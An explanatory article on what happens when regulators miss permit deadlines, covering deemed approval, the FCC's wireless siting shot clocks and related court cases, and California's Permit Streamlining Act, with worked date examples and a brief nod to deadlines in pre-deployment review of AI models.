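# Deemed Approval and Shot Clocks: What Happens When a Regulator Misses Its Deadline

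## What can happen when a regulator misses its deadline?

Many activities, such as putting up a building, selling a medicine or merging two companies, need permission from a public body. Legislators who worry about slow decisions often set a fixed period within which the regulator must act on an application. Such a limit is called a *shot clock*, after the timer in basketball, whatever the consequence of missing it. Under some laws the consequence is *deemed approval*, which means the application counts as approved because the regulator did not decide in time. "Deemed granted" and "tacit approval" mean the same, and European lawyers such as De Graaf and Hoogstra (2013) also write "tacit authorization" or "fictitious approval".

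Anyone who designs a *pre-deployment review*, in which a government body or an evaluator it recognises evaluates an AI model before its release, has to decide what happens if the reviewer misses its deadline. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety.

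A hypothetical firm applies to its county on Thursday 4 March 2027 for a permit to build a storage depot. The county has 60 days to decide, and a pause in the count moves the deadline to Tuesday 18 May. If no letter has arrived by the end of that day, then on 19 May the firm may have a permit, grounds for a lawsuit, its fee back or nothing at all, depending on the law under which it applied.

### The consequences, from weakest to strongest

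The outcomes below are ranked roughly by how much the firm gains from the county's silence, though a quick court order can be worth more than a returned fee.

1. *Nothing.* The firm goes on waiting. *Affirmative approval* is a rule under which the applicant may not proceed until the regulator has said yes, however late, and a deadline added to such a rule without any sanction leaves the applicant where it was. Missed deadlines are ordinary in the US federal government: Mastrodimos (2023) puts the number of statutory deadlines that agencies failed to meet at more than 1,400. Washington Monthly, writing about the deadlines for agencies to issue regulations, called them "essentially nonbinding".

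2. *A court order to decide.* The firm sues, and a judge tells the regulator to make up its mind. US federal courts disagree on whether a missed statutory deadline obliges the judge to give that order or is one factor among several, as Sylvester (2024) explains. Either way the judge cannot dictate the answer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, so the firm may win its case and receive a prompt refusal. The EU treaties contain a similar remedy against EU institutions. Eliantonio (2020), in *Silence of the EU Authorities*, notes that it lets the court review the legality of the inaction without turning the silence into a yes or a no.

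3. *A refund.* The county returns the application fee and carries on with its review. Legislators can also attach a refund to a stronger consequence, and the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, proposes deemed approval and the fee back together.

4. *Deemed denial.* Silence counts as refusal. This looks like a penalty on the wrong party, but its usual purpose is to give the applicant something to appeal against, and an appeal body may be able to grant what the county would not. ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, calls this the negative model of administrative silence and deemed approval the positive model. Most of the legal systems it describes have both.

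5. *A right to sue, with a presumption against the regulator.* The firm still has to go to court, but it starts ahead: the judge presumes that the delay was unreasonable and the regulator has to show otherwise. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose this consequence for mobile-phone sites in 2009. As Next TV's *FCC Adopts Shot Clock On Wireless Tower Siting* reported, no application would count as granted merely because the time had passed.

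6. *Expiry of a waiting period.* A *waiting period* is a time during which an applicant may not proceed, and after which it may unless the regulator has objected. The regulator issues no approval. Large US mergers work this way. The federal statute, GovInfo's *Premerger notification and waiting period*, bars the purchase until the period has expired. That is typically 30 days, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* gives the moment of expiry as 11.59 p.m. Eastern Time on the thirtieth day, with no formal notice of clearance. A reviewing agency that wants longer must ask both parties for more information before then, in what the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies concerned) calls a second request.

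7. *Deemed approval.* The firm holds a permit by operation of law. New Hampshire has a general rule of this kind for its agencies, *N.H. Rev. Stat. § 541-A:29-a*, which covers any application, petition or request on which an agency misses a legal time limit, with one statutory exception.

The last two are easy to confuse because the firm can start building on 19 May in both. Deemed approval gives the firm a permit, which it can show to a lender and which a neighbour may be able to challenge. When a waiting period ends, the firm can build because the regulator has not objected, but it has no permit.

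When legislators attach an automatic consequence to a missed deadline, they must choose what it will be, and it need not favour the applicant. The Congressional Research Service describes "hammer" provisions, which Congress uses to penalise agencies that are late in writing regulations. Under a 1984 waste law, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the regulations on them were not issued in time. Under a 1990 food-labelling law, the agency's draft rules would become final if it missed the deadline. A *lapse* is also automatic. It occurs when a temporary order ends because the regulator has not renewed it or made it final in time.

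### What the deadline leaves open

The rule "the county must decide within 60 days" sets a complete deadline but doesn't settle the firm's position on day 61. A firm deadline doesn't imply an automatic permit, though people who argue about shot clocks often assume it does. The FCC's history shows that the deadline and the consequence can change separately. Its clocks of 90 and 150 days for ordinary wireless sites date from 2009, when the consequence of missing them was a presumption in court. In a proceeding opened in September 2025, the FCC considered replacing that consequence with deemed approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026).

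Legislators can also forget to specify a consequence. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, warned about this in *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978). It recommended that any statute with a time limit expressly state whether affected people can enforce the limit in court and what relief they can get. Where Congress intends the limit only as a yardstick, ACUS suggested that agencies report missed deadlines to Congress.

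Lawmakers also choose separately whether anyone can intervene after the default has taken effect. Suppose that on 20 May a county engineer finds that the depot will flood the street below. The county can stop the works only if the law lets it revisit a deemed approval, and by then the firm may have poured its foundations. French planning law takes a middle course by letting the authority withdraw a tacit building permit only if the permit is illegal and only within three months. After that, the authority can withdraw it only at the holder's request. In *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved*, Huckelbridge (2025) told local planning directors that California's June 2025 changes to its deemed-approval process left the existing appeal process for coastal projects unchanged. Deemed approval is a much milder rule with a workable power of correction than without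 one, even if the deadline and default are the same.

### The parts of a clock

The firm's 60 days ended on 18 May, as shown in the count below, which uses the method from the FCC's rule for larger wireless sites, as reproduced by FindLaw. Day one is the day after filing, every calendar day counts, and the clock pauses from the day after the regulator's notice until the day the applicant answers it.

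| Date in 2027 | Event | Review days used |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March | The firm files | 0 |
| Wednesday 10 March | The county writes that the drainage plan is missing | 6 |
| 11 to 25 March | The clock stands still for 15 days; the firm sends the plan on the 25th | 6 |
| Friday 26 March | The clock runs again | 7 |
| Tuesday 18 May | Last day for a decision | 60 |

The period is 75 calendar days, made up of the original 60 plus 15 for the pause. Counting 5 March as the first day, it ends on 18 May. Without the pause it would have ended on Monday 3 May. If the 60 days had been working days, the review would have taken twelve weeks even without the pause, not counting public holidays.

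A regulator can delay *filing* by insisting on meetings before it will accept the papers. The FCC's rule deals with this by including in the clock any pre-application period that the local authority asserts. Next comes the *completeness review*, the first check of whether an application contains everything required, which often determines when the clock starts. Under some laws, the clock starts only once the file is complete. In a US merger, it usually starts when both parties have filed and the fee has been paid. In the depot case, it started on filing, and the completeness review could only interrupt it.

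That interruption is called *tolling*. The clock can pause, for example, by agreement or while the applicant supplies missing information. Tolling is fair to a regulator that cannot assess a plan it has not seen, but it also gives a slow regulator a reason to keep asking for more information. The Center for Progressive Reform raised this objection to a proposal about the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules. It argued that if the clock stopped while an agency answered the office's comments, the office would have a reason to send more of them. The FCC's rule limits such requests. The authority's notice must identify each missing document and the regulation that requires it, and for larger sites the authority must send the notice within 30 days of filing. If the applicant's answer is still inadequate, the authority has 10 days to object again.

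For small wireless sites, a first notice of this kind restarts the clock at zero when the applicant answers, rather than pausing it, according to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2019). On the depot's dates, a restart would have moved the last day from 18 May to Monday 24 May, because the county would have regained the six review days it had already used. The extension is this short only because a notice must arrive within 10 days of filing to restart the clock. If a regulator could restart it on day 59, the deadline would do little to limit delay.

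An *extension* moves the deadline by agreement. Applicants should read the statute before signing one because in New Hampshire, for example, an applicant who has agreed in writing to give the agency more time cannot then receive the permit by default. If the *expiry* date falls on a holiday, the FCC's rule moves it to the next business day.

The next part, after expiry, is *notice*, which the firm needs because a deemed approval comes without a written permit. New Hampshire gives the applicant a right to written confirmation within 14 days of asking. Neighbours also need notice, and they need it earlier so that they can object. California's statute, also in FindLaw's collection, lets an applicant sue to make the agency give the public notice or hold the hearing that it failed to provide. The last part is *challenge*, which covers who may go to court and how soon. Under the FCC's rule, an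 applicant must wait for the clock to run out before suing over a failure to act.

### Whether silence should count as yes

Supporters of default approval point first to the harm delays cause. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, blames permit delays in its model bill, the *Permitting Approval Timeliness Act* (2024), for raising building costs and making homes harder to find. Neenan (2026), in *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting*, quotes a broadband trade group's lawyer, who told the FCC that even 30 extra days can make a company reschedule construction, bring its crews back and miss the building season.

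The official who causes a delay rarely bears the consequences. An official who approves a depot that floods a street will face complaints, but leaving the application undecided costs the firm money and the county very little. Default approval is meant to correct that imbalance by making inaction a decision the office has to answer for.

Silence is also hard to challenge. A refusal normally comes with reasons that the applicant can contest, but ACUS found in 1978 that US courts had granted relief for mere delay only occasionally and in egregious cases. In the 1984 case that supplied the standard test for unreasonable delay, the court declined to order a decision after five years because the agency assured it that the matter was progressing. ACUS was sceptical of statutory deadlines in general, but made an exception for some licensing and clearance cases, where a late decision deprives both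 the applicant and the public of a substantial benefit. ACUS's *Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (2023) still lists that advice among its "valuable resources".

The most obvious objection to deemed approval is that a project can be approved because 60 days have passed, even if nobody has checked its drainage. Local governments raised this objection about safety in the broadband dispute that Neenan describes. They also doubted that delays were widespread, since companies had listed few of them compared with the number of local governments in the country. A neighbour who expected a hearing may also find that the permit was approved without one. ACUS had noted that time limits can conflict with the right of interested persons to a full and fair hearing, and judges cited that conflict when they declined to enforce the limits strictly.

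Workload is the objection that matters most for a small reviewer. ACUS listed a sudden, substantial increase in caseload among the circumstances that may justify a late decision. Under deemed approval that excuse has no effect, so two identical depots can get different outcomes because one application arrived in a busy month. Officials can respond by working faster, and hammer provisions do seem to make agencies write regulations faster. But the Congressional Research Service also cites a case study in which the agency met its hammer deadlines by neglecting other duties and passing decisions to junior staff, with arguably too little time to resolve some of the science. Officials can also avoid deemed approval by refusing an application on day 59, because it takes effect only if they make no decision in time.

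A simple sum helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that a late application would wait another $d$ days for its decision, at a cost of $c$ per day, and that a finished review would have stopped a share $p$ of such applications, each of which does harm $h$ if it goes ahead. Letting late applications through is then the cheaper rule when

$$p \times h < c \times d.$$

If waiting 40 more days costs 5,000 dollars a day, the delay costs 200,000 dollars per application. If review would have stopped one application in fifty, default approval is better as long as the average harm from a bad application is below 10 million dollars. By this measure, default approval would be better for most depots but probably not for a dangerous medicine.

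The rule itself can also change these quantities. The prospect of a default may make officials quicker, which shrinks $d$. It may also attract weak applications to an office known to be overloaded, which raises $p$. A power to revoke lowers $h$, but only where the regulator can use it before the damage is done. EU law seems to set the default mainly by the size of the possible harm. Across the five areas of law that *Silence of the EU authorities* compares, the potential risk to the public interest or the budget determines whether silence counts as approval or refusal.

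## How do the FCC's wireless siting shot clocks work?

A carrier that wants to mount an antenna on a tower, roof or street light needs permission from the town or county. The FCC doesn't grant that permission, but it limits how long local governments can take to decide, under two federal statutes. If a local government misses its deadline, the carrier can sue under one statute, while under the other its application is deemed approved.

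### A lawsuit under one statute, a permit under the other

Congress passed the older provision, section 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act, in 1996. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained in *League of California Cities v. FCC* (2024) that the provision generally preserves local zoning authority over wireless sites but limits it. A town may not unreasonably discriminate between companies that offer equivalent services, prohibit or effectively prohibit wireless service, or refuse a site because of radio emissions that comply with federal limits. It must also act on an application "within a reasonable period of time". An applicant that receives a refusal, or no answer, has 30 days to sue, and the court must expedite the case.

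Congress did not say how long a reasonable period was, so in 2009 the FCC set shot clocks of 90 days for *collocation*, which means adding equipment to an existing structure, and 150 days for other sites. According to the FCC's *Build America* (2025), the notice that opened its current siting proceeding, a town that missed the deadline was presumed to have failed to act, though it could still try to persuade the judge that the particular application needed more time.

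Local governments led by Arlington, Texas, disputed the FCC's power to set these periods. A federal appeals court upheld the 2009 ruling in 2012, and the Supreme Court affirmed in *City of Arlington v. FCC* in 2013, without considering whether the 90- and 150-day periods were appropriate. The justices held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even when the reading concerns the extent of the agency's own power. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so any new FCC rule about silence under section 332(c)(7) would have to match the courts' own view of the best reading of the statute.

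The newer provision, section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012, is much stricter with local governments. They "may not deny, and shall approve" a request to add, remove or replace transmission equipment on an existing tower or base station, provided the modification does not substantially change the structure's physical dimensions. Congress again set no deadline. As the Ninth Circuit recounts, the FCC reasoned in 2014 that a duty to approve implies a duty to approve within a reasonable time. It gave local governments 60 days. If they neither approve nor deny the request by then, it counts as granted. The grant takes effect once the applicant notifies the local government in writing, after the deadline, that it is relying on the grant.

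Montgomery County, Maryland, challenged the 2014 order in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for its region. Courts read the Tenth Amendment as preventing Congress from commanding state and local officials to carry out a federal programme, and the words "shall approve" in section 6409(a) look much like such a command. In 2015 the court upheld the FCC's rules, finding the deemed-approval procedure constitutional because it "does not require the states to take any action at all". If an official ignores a request, the permit is granted without a signature. Deemed approval therefore puts pressure on slow officials and also lets the federal duty take effect without compelling them to act.

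### One tower request, from filing to notice

Suppose a carrier rents space on a 120-foot tower on a farm. It wants to install newer antennas, which would raise the tower by 10 feet, and add two equipment cabinets at the base.

The carrier first has to work out whether this is a substantial change. A tower outside the public right-of-way (the street and its verges) may grow by 10 per cent, or by the height of one more antenna array set no more than 20 feet from the nearest existing antenna, whichever is greater. Ten per cent of 120 feet is 12 feet, so a 10-foot rise passes without the alternative test. The number of cabinets may not exceed what is standard for the technology, with a maximum of four. The carrier also checks that it will not dig outside the existing site, spoil a disguise or break a condition of the tower's original permit, though a town can't use a permit condition to forbid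 an increase in size that the FCC's limits allow.

The carrier files on Monday 5 April 2027, with drawings that show all this. The 60-day deadline is Friday 4 June. The town has until 5 May to report that something is missing, and it may ask only for material that helps it determine whether the request qualifies. On 26 April, day 21, it asks for the cabinets' dimensions. The carrier sends them on 6 May. The clock, paused for ten days, resumes on 7 May, and the deadline moves to Monday 14 June. If the dimensions were still missing, the town could write again by 16 May, but it could not raise a new point in that second letter.

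The town issues no decision on the 14th. The carrier still can't start work, because the approval takes effect only when the carrier notifies the town in writing, which it does on Wednesday 16 June. The letter gives the town a clear date for the approval and a last warning that it has overlooked an application. If the town's engineer then measures the drawings and finds that the actual increase exceeds the limits, the town has to take the matter to court.

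If the town had refused the request on 10 June because the change was substantial, the request would have become an ordinary collocation application outside section 6409(a). A new 90-day clock would have started that day, and if the town had missed that deadline, the carrier would have had to sue rather than receive a permit automatically. A town that wants to stop a modification therefore has to refuse it before the first clock runs out.

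### Small cells and the remedy the FCC turned down

By 2018 carriers were installing large numbers of *small cells*, low-powered sites that often sit on street lights and utility poles. The FCC's definition generally requires the structure to be no taller than 50 feet, or not much taller than its neighbours, and each antenna to be no bigger than three cubic feet. The FCC's 2018 small-cell order set shorter periods for these facilities under section 332(c)(7), with 60 days for one on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. The order took effect on 14 January 2019, according to the Federal Register (2018). The FCC kept the 2009 periods for larger sites and wrote them into its rules.

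The order also removed some of the ways a town could extend a deadline. The clock starts when the applicant submits the application, whether or not the town considers it complete. It covers every permit the site needs, so a town that grants zoning approval on day 50 but does not act on the street-works permit in time still misses the deadline. It also applies when a carrier files for many small cells in one batch. But a town can restart the clock if it sends an early first notice of missing documents. Later notices only pause it, as they do for larger sites.

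| Request | Statute | Days | Effect of a timely first notice that the application is incomplete | If the local government stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification that does not substantially change an existing site | 6409(a) | 60 | Within 30 days: pauses the clock | Deemed approval, effective on the applicant's written notice |
| Small cell on an existing structure | 332(c)(7) | 60 | Within 10 days: restarts the clock | Lawsuit, with a presumption that the delay unlawfully prohibits service |
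| Small cell on a new structure | 332(c)(7) | 90 | Within 10 days: restarts the clock | The same |
| Other collocation | 332(c)(7) | 90 | Within 30 days: pauses the clock | Lawsuit, with a presumption that the delay was unreasonable |
| Other new site | 332(c)(7) | 150 | Within 30 days: pauses the clock | The same |

Carriers wanted deemed approval for small cells too, but the FCC strengthened their case in court instead. A town that misses a small-cell deadline has failed to act, as before, but the FCC now also presumes that the town has unlawfully prohibited wireless service. This matters because a judge who finds only that a town is late may simply order it to decide. A finding that the delay prohibits service gives the judge a reason to order the permit. The FCC expected judges to order permits in most cases, but it left the choice of remedy to them.

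Federal judges have responded differently to missed deadlines. In 2022 a judge in New York found that the town of Colonie had missed its deadline on an AT&T small cell, and ordered it to approve the application and issue every necessary permit immediately. In 2023 a judge in California found that Berkeley had missed its deadline on a Verizon application and had failed to show that it needed more time. But the judge declined to issue an injunction and postponed deciding on a remedy until the court had resolved another claim in the case, which left Verizon without a permit.

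In 2018, the FCC decided against deemed approval because it expected the new periods and the stronger presumption to address the concerns behind the idea. It conceded that "there may be merit" in deemed approval and said it might consider it again if those changes fell short.

In *City of Portland v. United States* (9th Cir. 2020), carriers argued that the FCC's refusal to adopt deemed approval for small cells was arbitrary, because the FCC had found that delay was a serious obstacle and had already adopted deemed approval for tower modifications. The court upheld the refusal because the FCC had reasonably explained why it expected the new framework to reduce the delays that had persisted under the old one. The judges accepted that the FCC could first try strengthening carriers' lawsuits over missed deadlines, without deciding that it had to or that the lawsuits would work. The court also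 upheld the small-cell clocks and limits on fees, but struck down parts of the FCC's rules on how local governments may regulate the appearance of small cells.

### Why the narrower class gets the stronger remedy

A tower modification and a small cell on an existing pole both have a 60-day clock, but the consequences of a missed deadline differ. If a town misses the deadline for a tower modification, the equipment's owner can send a letter and start work, and the town must go to court to stop it. For a small cell, the owner must sue within 30 days and hope the judge rules as the one in Colonie did.

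A missed deadline results in approval for a qualifying tower modification but not for a small cell, because the town has discretion only over the small cell. Congress requires the town to approve a qualifying modification, so automatic approval takes no choice away from it. Under Section 332(c)(7), the town may refuse a small cell if it has substantial evidence and stays within the statutory limits. If silence counted as approval for small cells, some carriers would receive permits that a town acting on time would properly have refused.

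The share $p$ in the earlier sum, of late applications that a finished review would have stopped, is much lower for section 6409(a) requests than for new sites. The town can refuse a 6409(a) request only if it doesn't qualify, as when the 10-foot rise turns out to be 25 feet, or if it breaches ordinary safety codes, whereas it can refuse a new site on any ground it could defend. The possible harm is usually smaller too, because the approved tower is already standing where neighbours can see it, while a new one may go up next to somebody's house.

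The statutes also differ on remedies. Congress didn't specify in section 6409(a) what happens after a missed deadline, so the FCC could supply a rule. Congress did provide a prompt lawsuit as the remedy in section 332(c)(7), so an agency that adds deemed approval has to explain why the lawsuit isn't meant to be the only remedy.

This defence of the 2014 rule assumes that the request qualifies, but if the town stays silent, only the applicant has checked. The applicant's reading of "substantially change" then prevails unless the town sues. A narrower definition of a substantial change means the town must approve more requests and can approve more of them by accident, so local governments and the FCC have fought hard over the definition.

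### The 2020 ruling on definitions and the start of the clock

In 2020 the FCC issued what it called a clarification of the 2014 rules. Among other things, the ruling addressed towns that required preliminary steps before treating an application as filed. Under the ruling, the 60 days start when the applicant has taken the first step that the town's procedure requires and submitted documents showing that the modification qualifies.

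Cities and municipal associations representing about 780 municipalities challenged the ruling, and the Ninth Circuit decided the case in September 2024. The main legal issue was whether the FCC had explained its existing rules or changed them. An agency may explain an existing rule without consulting the public, but it must publish a proposal and invite comments before changing one. The FCC had not invited comments, so the court compared each "clarification" with the 2014 text.

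The court upheld most of the challenged provisions. It held that the FCC's ruling on when the clock starts was consistent with the 2014 order. It also upheld the FCC's method for measuring the gap between old and new antennas, its limits on equipment cabinets, and its requirement that a town produce express evidence that a feature it wants to protect was part of the original approval. Judge Mark Bennett dissented on the clock. He considered the FCC's ruling inconsistent with unambiguous language in the 2014 order, and therefore a new rule that the FCC had adopted without the required procedure.

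A modification is substantial if it would defeat a structure's "concealment elements". The FCC's 2020 ruling limited that phrase to features that make a mast look like something else, such as a pine tree or a flagpole. But many towns hide masts by requiring them to stand behind trees or a fence. Under the FCC's reading, a taller antenna that showed above the trees would not defeat concealment. The court found this reading inconsistent with the 2014 rules and sent the FCC back to consult the public.

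The judgment left the 60-day clock and the deemed-approval rule intact but reduced the number of requests to which they clearly applied. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, complains that local governments now have more latitude to treat aesthetic conditions as protected concealment, and so to refuse modifications as substantial changes. If a local government can refuse a modification on that ground, missing the deadline should not produce a valid permit either.

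### How often do local governments miss the deadline?

No national count of late decisions seems to exist. In September 2025, after 16 years of running shot clocks, the FCC was still seeking comments on whether the clocks had sped up permitting or reduced litigation, and how often towns reported an incomplete application close to the deadline. It also asked companies to estimate the cost of each day's delay. One would need this information to judge whether deemed approval is worth its risks.

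CTIA, the wireless industry's main trade association, credits the reforms of the first Trump administration with a 110 per cent increase in small cells since 2018, and reports that the number of operational cell sites has risen by 24 per cent. But carriers were building their 5G networks in those years and would have needed more sites under any rules. Isolating the effect of the clocks would require comparing places where they changed the timetable with places where they didn't. The FCC found in 2018 that many localities already processed applications faster than the new deadlines required, so the clocks may have changed little there.

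The FCC's *Build America* (2026), a proposal on permits for wired networks, provides somewhat richer evidence, with accounts from both sides. Crown Castle, which builds fibre networks, said that Los Angeles took nine months on average to issue a permit for underground fibre. T-Mobile described a city in Ohio where 13 departments and 70 people had to review a single application. Leawood, Kansas, deals with complete applications in one or two business days, and San Luis Obispo, California, takes 15 working days on average. Although its members have an interest in complaining, the trade association ACA Connects said that they found most local agencies responsive.

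These examples show that some cities are very slow, but not how common that is. Companies and cities each submit the cases that best support their side. The wired applications were also not subject to the wireless clocks, so a nine-month wait for a fibre permit isn't a missed wireless deadline. Even the individual stories are disputed. A builder called Intrepid blamed local requirements for months and years of delay in several states, but local authorities in Minnesota replied that Intrepid had taken months to complete an application. A useful count would have to record who was responsible for each week, which the rules on pausing the clock are supposed to determine.

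A count of missed deadlines would also leave out decisions that meet the deadline only in form. In a 2020 Massachusetts case, the city of Cambridge and ExteNet Systems, another network builder, had agreed to extend the clock. On the last day, the city refused the application because it was incomplete. The court found no violation. The judge reasoned that a town that fails to report missing documents early can no longer pause the clock, but can still refuse the application because of them. Deemed approval would not have helped ExteNet, since the city had acted in time.

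### Proposals to extend deemed approval

In 2025 the FCC returned to the remedy it had declined in 2018. It also asked whether to extend the 2018 reforms, which had "largely focused on small cells", to full-sized towers, according to a statement accompanying the proposal (FCC, 2025). The agency also proposed readopting its 2020 definition of concealment, this time after public comment. As an example, it considered a mast that a town had approved on condition that trees hid it. The FCC reasoned that the owner could raise the mast above the trees, because no one could reasonably be expected to replace mature trees with taller ones.

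CTIA asked for deemed approval as a "reasonable backstop" and wanted the FCC to specify that it counts as a legally valid permit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Industry Wants FCC to Cap Local Permitting Fees, Impose Shot Clocks* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for the remedy on every wireless clock, arguing that lawsuits take time and stall investment. It also proposed a 15-day clock, half the time a town now has to check whether an application is complete, for modest upgrades that the applicant certifies as serving public safety. These upgrades would be deemed approved if the town missed the deadline.

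On the other side, California's utilities commission told the FCC that towers raise safety questions that often need case-by-case analysis, especially in a disaster-prone state where networks have to keep working through emergencies. *Localities Need to Respond to FCC Rulemaking Proceeding* (2025), an alert from the law firm BBK to its local-government clients, called the proposals a long-standing industry wish list. Local governments also asked for 15 more days to answer opposing comments. The FCC (2026) refused in January, partly because it considered further delay not in the public interest.

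The FCC has suggested justifying deemed approval on the ground that an unreasonable delay has the effect of prohibiting service, which section 332(c)(7) forbids. It can point out that when permits are late, carriers abandon sites or scale back their plans to pay for the delay. But a town can rebut a presumption that delay prohibits service in court before anything goes up, whereas deemed approval would let the carrier build first. An unlawful delay also doesn't show that the application deserved to succeed, since the town might have had a good reason to refuse it. The argument for deemed approval is strongest if courts order the permit nearly every time anyway, because the lawsuit then adds only cost, but Berkeley's case suggests that they don't.

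For wired networks, the FCC proposed a milder consequence in June 2026. Local governments would have 120 days to act on every permit that a cable route needs, counted from the first application or the first compulsory preliminary step. If they took longer, the FCC would presume that they had unlawfully prohibited service, and they could try to rebut the presumption. The agency meant 120 days to mark the point at which waiting makes companies cancel or shrink their projects, not the time a competent office needs, and it noted that many offices are much faster. Local governments objected that section 253, the statute behind the proposal, contains no requirement to act within a reasonable time. They argued that if a ban on prohibiting service already implied a deadline, Congress would not have needed to write one into section 332(c)(7).

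The same document describes a compromise that the FCC has used for cable television since 2007. A local authority has 90 days to decide on a new competitor's franchise if the company already has access to the streets, and 180 days if it doesn't. If the authority misses the deadline, the franchise counts as granted on an interim basis, and the company may begin service without waiting for a judge. Interim permission suits cable service because an operator can switch it off more easily than it can remove a 150-foot tower.

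The wireless proposal appears to have fallen behind its own timetable. In August 2026 the FCC's agenda projected that final rules would take effect on 2 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. At its September meeting the agency voted on other matters, including a rollback of environmental reviews for wireless projects (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). That vote removed one source of delay but did not change the local shot clocks. The October decisions in the National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026) include rules on spectrum, drones and testing laboratories. In late November, *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the December agenda included satellites and broadcast ownership. None of these reports mentions a final siting order.

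Congress could settle the matter by changing the statute. In April, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a new version of H.R. 2289, a broadband bill. According to the committee report in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would replace section 332(c)(7), which covers local siting, with text that preserves local zoning authority only "except as provided" there. Theodora Scarato, who campaigns against the bill for an environmental health charity, wrote in June that Congress had been unable to pass it (Scarato, 2026, *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr's Latest Reckless Proposal to Strip Local Authority*). The bill can still pass until this Congress ends in January 2027. A new statute could narrow the grounds on which a town may refuse a new tower, which the FCC cannot do by changing a deadline. If Congress did that first, deemed approval for new towers would be easier to defend, for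 the same reason that it is easier to defend for modifications now.

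## How do state permit laws turn a missed deadline into a permit?

The FCC reserved deemed approval for tower modifications, which a town has to approve anyway. Many state legislatures have applied it to ordinary planning decisions, where officials have discretion and might have refused the project or required a smaller building if they had finished their review. When Minnesota passed its statute in 1995, it joined "about two dozen states" with similar laws, according to *The "60 Day Rule"* (2011), a risk-management memo for municipalities.

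California's version, the Permit Streamlining Act, dates from 1977. It covers permits for individual projects, but not changes to a city's zoning or general plan. A city's failure to approve or refuse a project within the Act's time limits counts as approval under section 65956 of FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*. Developers have had trouble getting those time limits to start.

### Silence about whether the file is complete

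The *lead agency*, usually the city or county, has 30 calendar days to tell the developer in writing whether the application is complete. If the agency sends nothing and the application states that it is for a development permit, the application counts as complete, according to Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 65943*. The developer doesn't yet have a permit, but the agency can no longer claim to be waiting for documents.

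A city that finds gaps in an application must list all of them. Each time the developer resubmits, the city gets another 30 days, so an unwilling city could delay indefinitely if it could find a new gap every time. The city therefore may not ask in later reviews for anything it didn't ask for in the first, as the California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026) explains. The developer can also appeal a finding of incompleteness. If the city doesn't decide the appeal within 60 days, the application counts as complete.

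### Why the decision clock seldom started

For most projects, a complete application still doesn't start the decision clock. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires a city to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, unless the project is exempt. The study may end in a full environmental impact report or in a *negative declaration*, a finding that the project will have no significant effect. The decision deadline depends on the type of project and review.

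| Type of project | What starts the clock | Days to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Project with an environmental impact report | The city certifies the report | 180 |
| Housing with such a report | The same | 90 |
| Housing with such a report that also meets affordability conditions | The same | 60 |
| Project exempt from CEQA under the older exemptions | The city determines that it is exempt | 60 |
| Housing under the CEQA exemption created in 2025 | Consultation with Native American tribes ends | 30 |
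| Housing that the city must judge by fixed standards alone | The city receives a complete application | 60 |

The 180-day period appears in section 65950, as reproduced in a California Legislature (2025) bill. The last two rows come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 130* (2025), a housing law that took effect on 30 June 2025. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 65957*, the city and the developer can extend a period once, by written agreement, for up to 90 days. They can't waive the limits in any other way, so a city can't demand an open-ended waiver in exchange for its cooperation.

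In the first four rows, the city takes the step that starts the clock. Before 2025, an agency did not have to act until it agreed that the CEQA review was complete, which left "numerous projects in CEQA limbo", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A city that wanted more time could leave the review unfinished.

*Is Permit Streamlining Act a New Protection Or a False Hope?* (Bronowski, 1991) describes a developer's attempt to claim a permit for a retail project on the Venice seafront. Los Angeles accepted the first applications in October 1988, took 16 months to finish the initial environmental study, and never completed the negative declaration. The City Attorney concluded that the city had missed the deadlines in both CEQA and the Permit Streamlining Act, so the project was approved by operation of law. In July 1990, the zoning administrator approved all six of the developer's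 requests without conditions. This was the first time a developer had successfully invoked the Act in Los Angeles, 13 years after it passed.

Local opponents sued and appealed to the city's Board of Zoning Appeals, where the state Attorney General's office argued that the Act was never meant to override CEQA. The board sided with the opponents and sent the project back for full processing. Los Angeles then stopped accepting permit applications until the applicant had environmental clearance, which kept the clock from starting early. Other cities delayed acceptance by asking for more detail.

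Developers did get automatic approval for a 178-unit complex in Salinas. The California Court of Appeal upheld it in *Orsi v. City Council* (1990), but Bronowski notes that the court relied on the fact that the planning commission had already adopted a negative declaration. In the same year, another court held that the Act doesn't apply to a project that conflicts with the general plan or zoning. A developer who needs both a rezoning and a permit can therefore be left waiting indefinitely for the rezoning, and can't get the permit by default in the meantime.

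For qualifying housing, the 2025 exemption removes the environmental study, which was the city's main way of delaying the deadline. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, expected that developers might therefore be able to make better use of the Act.

### An apartment building under the 2025 rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer files plans for an apartment building that qualifies for the new exemption. The city has until 31 March to check the application, and on 24 March it writes that the parking plan is missing. The developer sends the plan on 12 April, which gives the city another 30 days, until 12 May. The city doesn't reply by then, so the application counts as complete.

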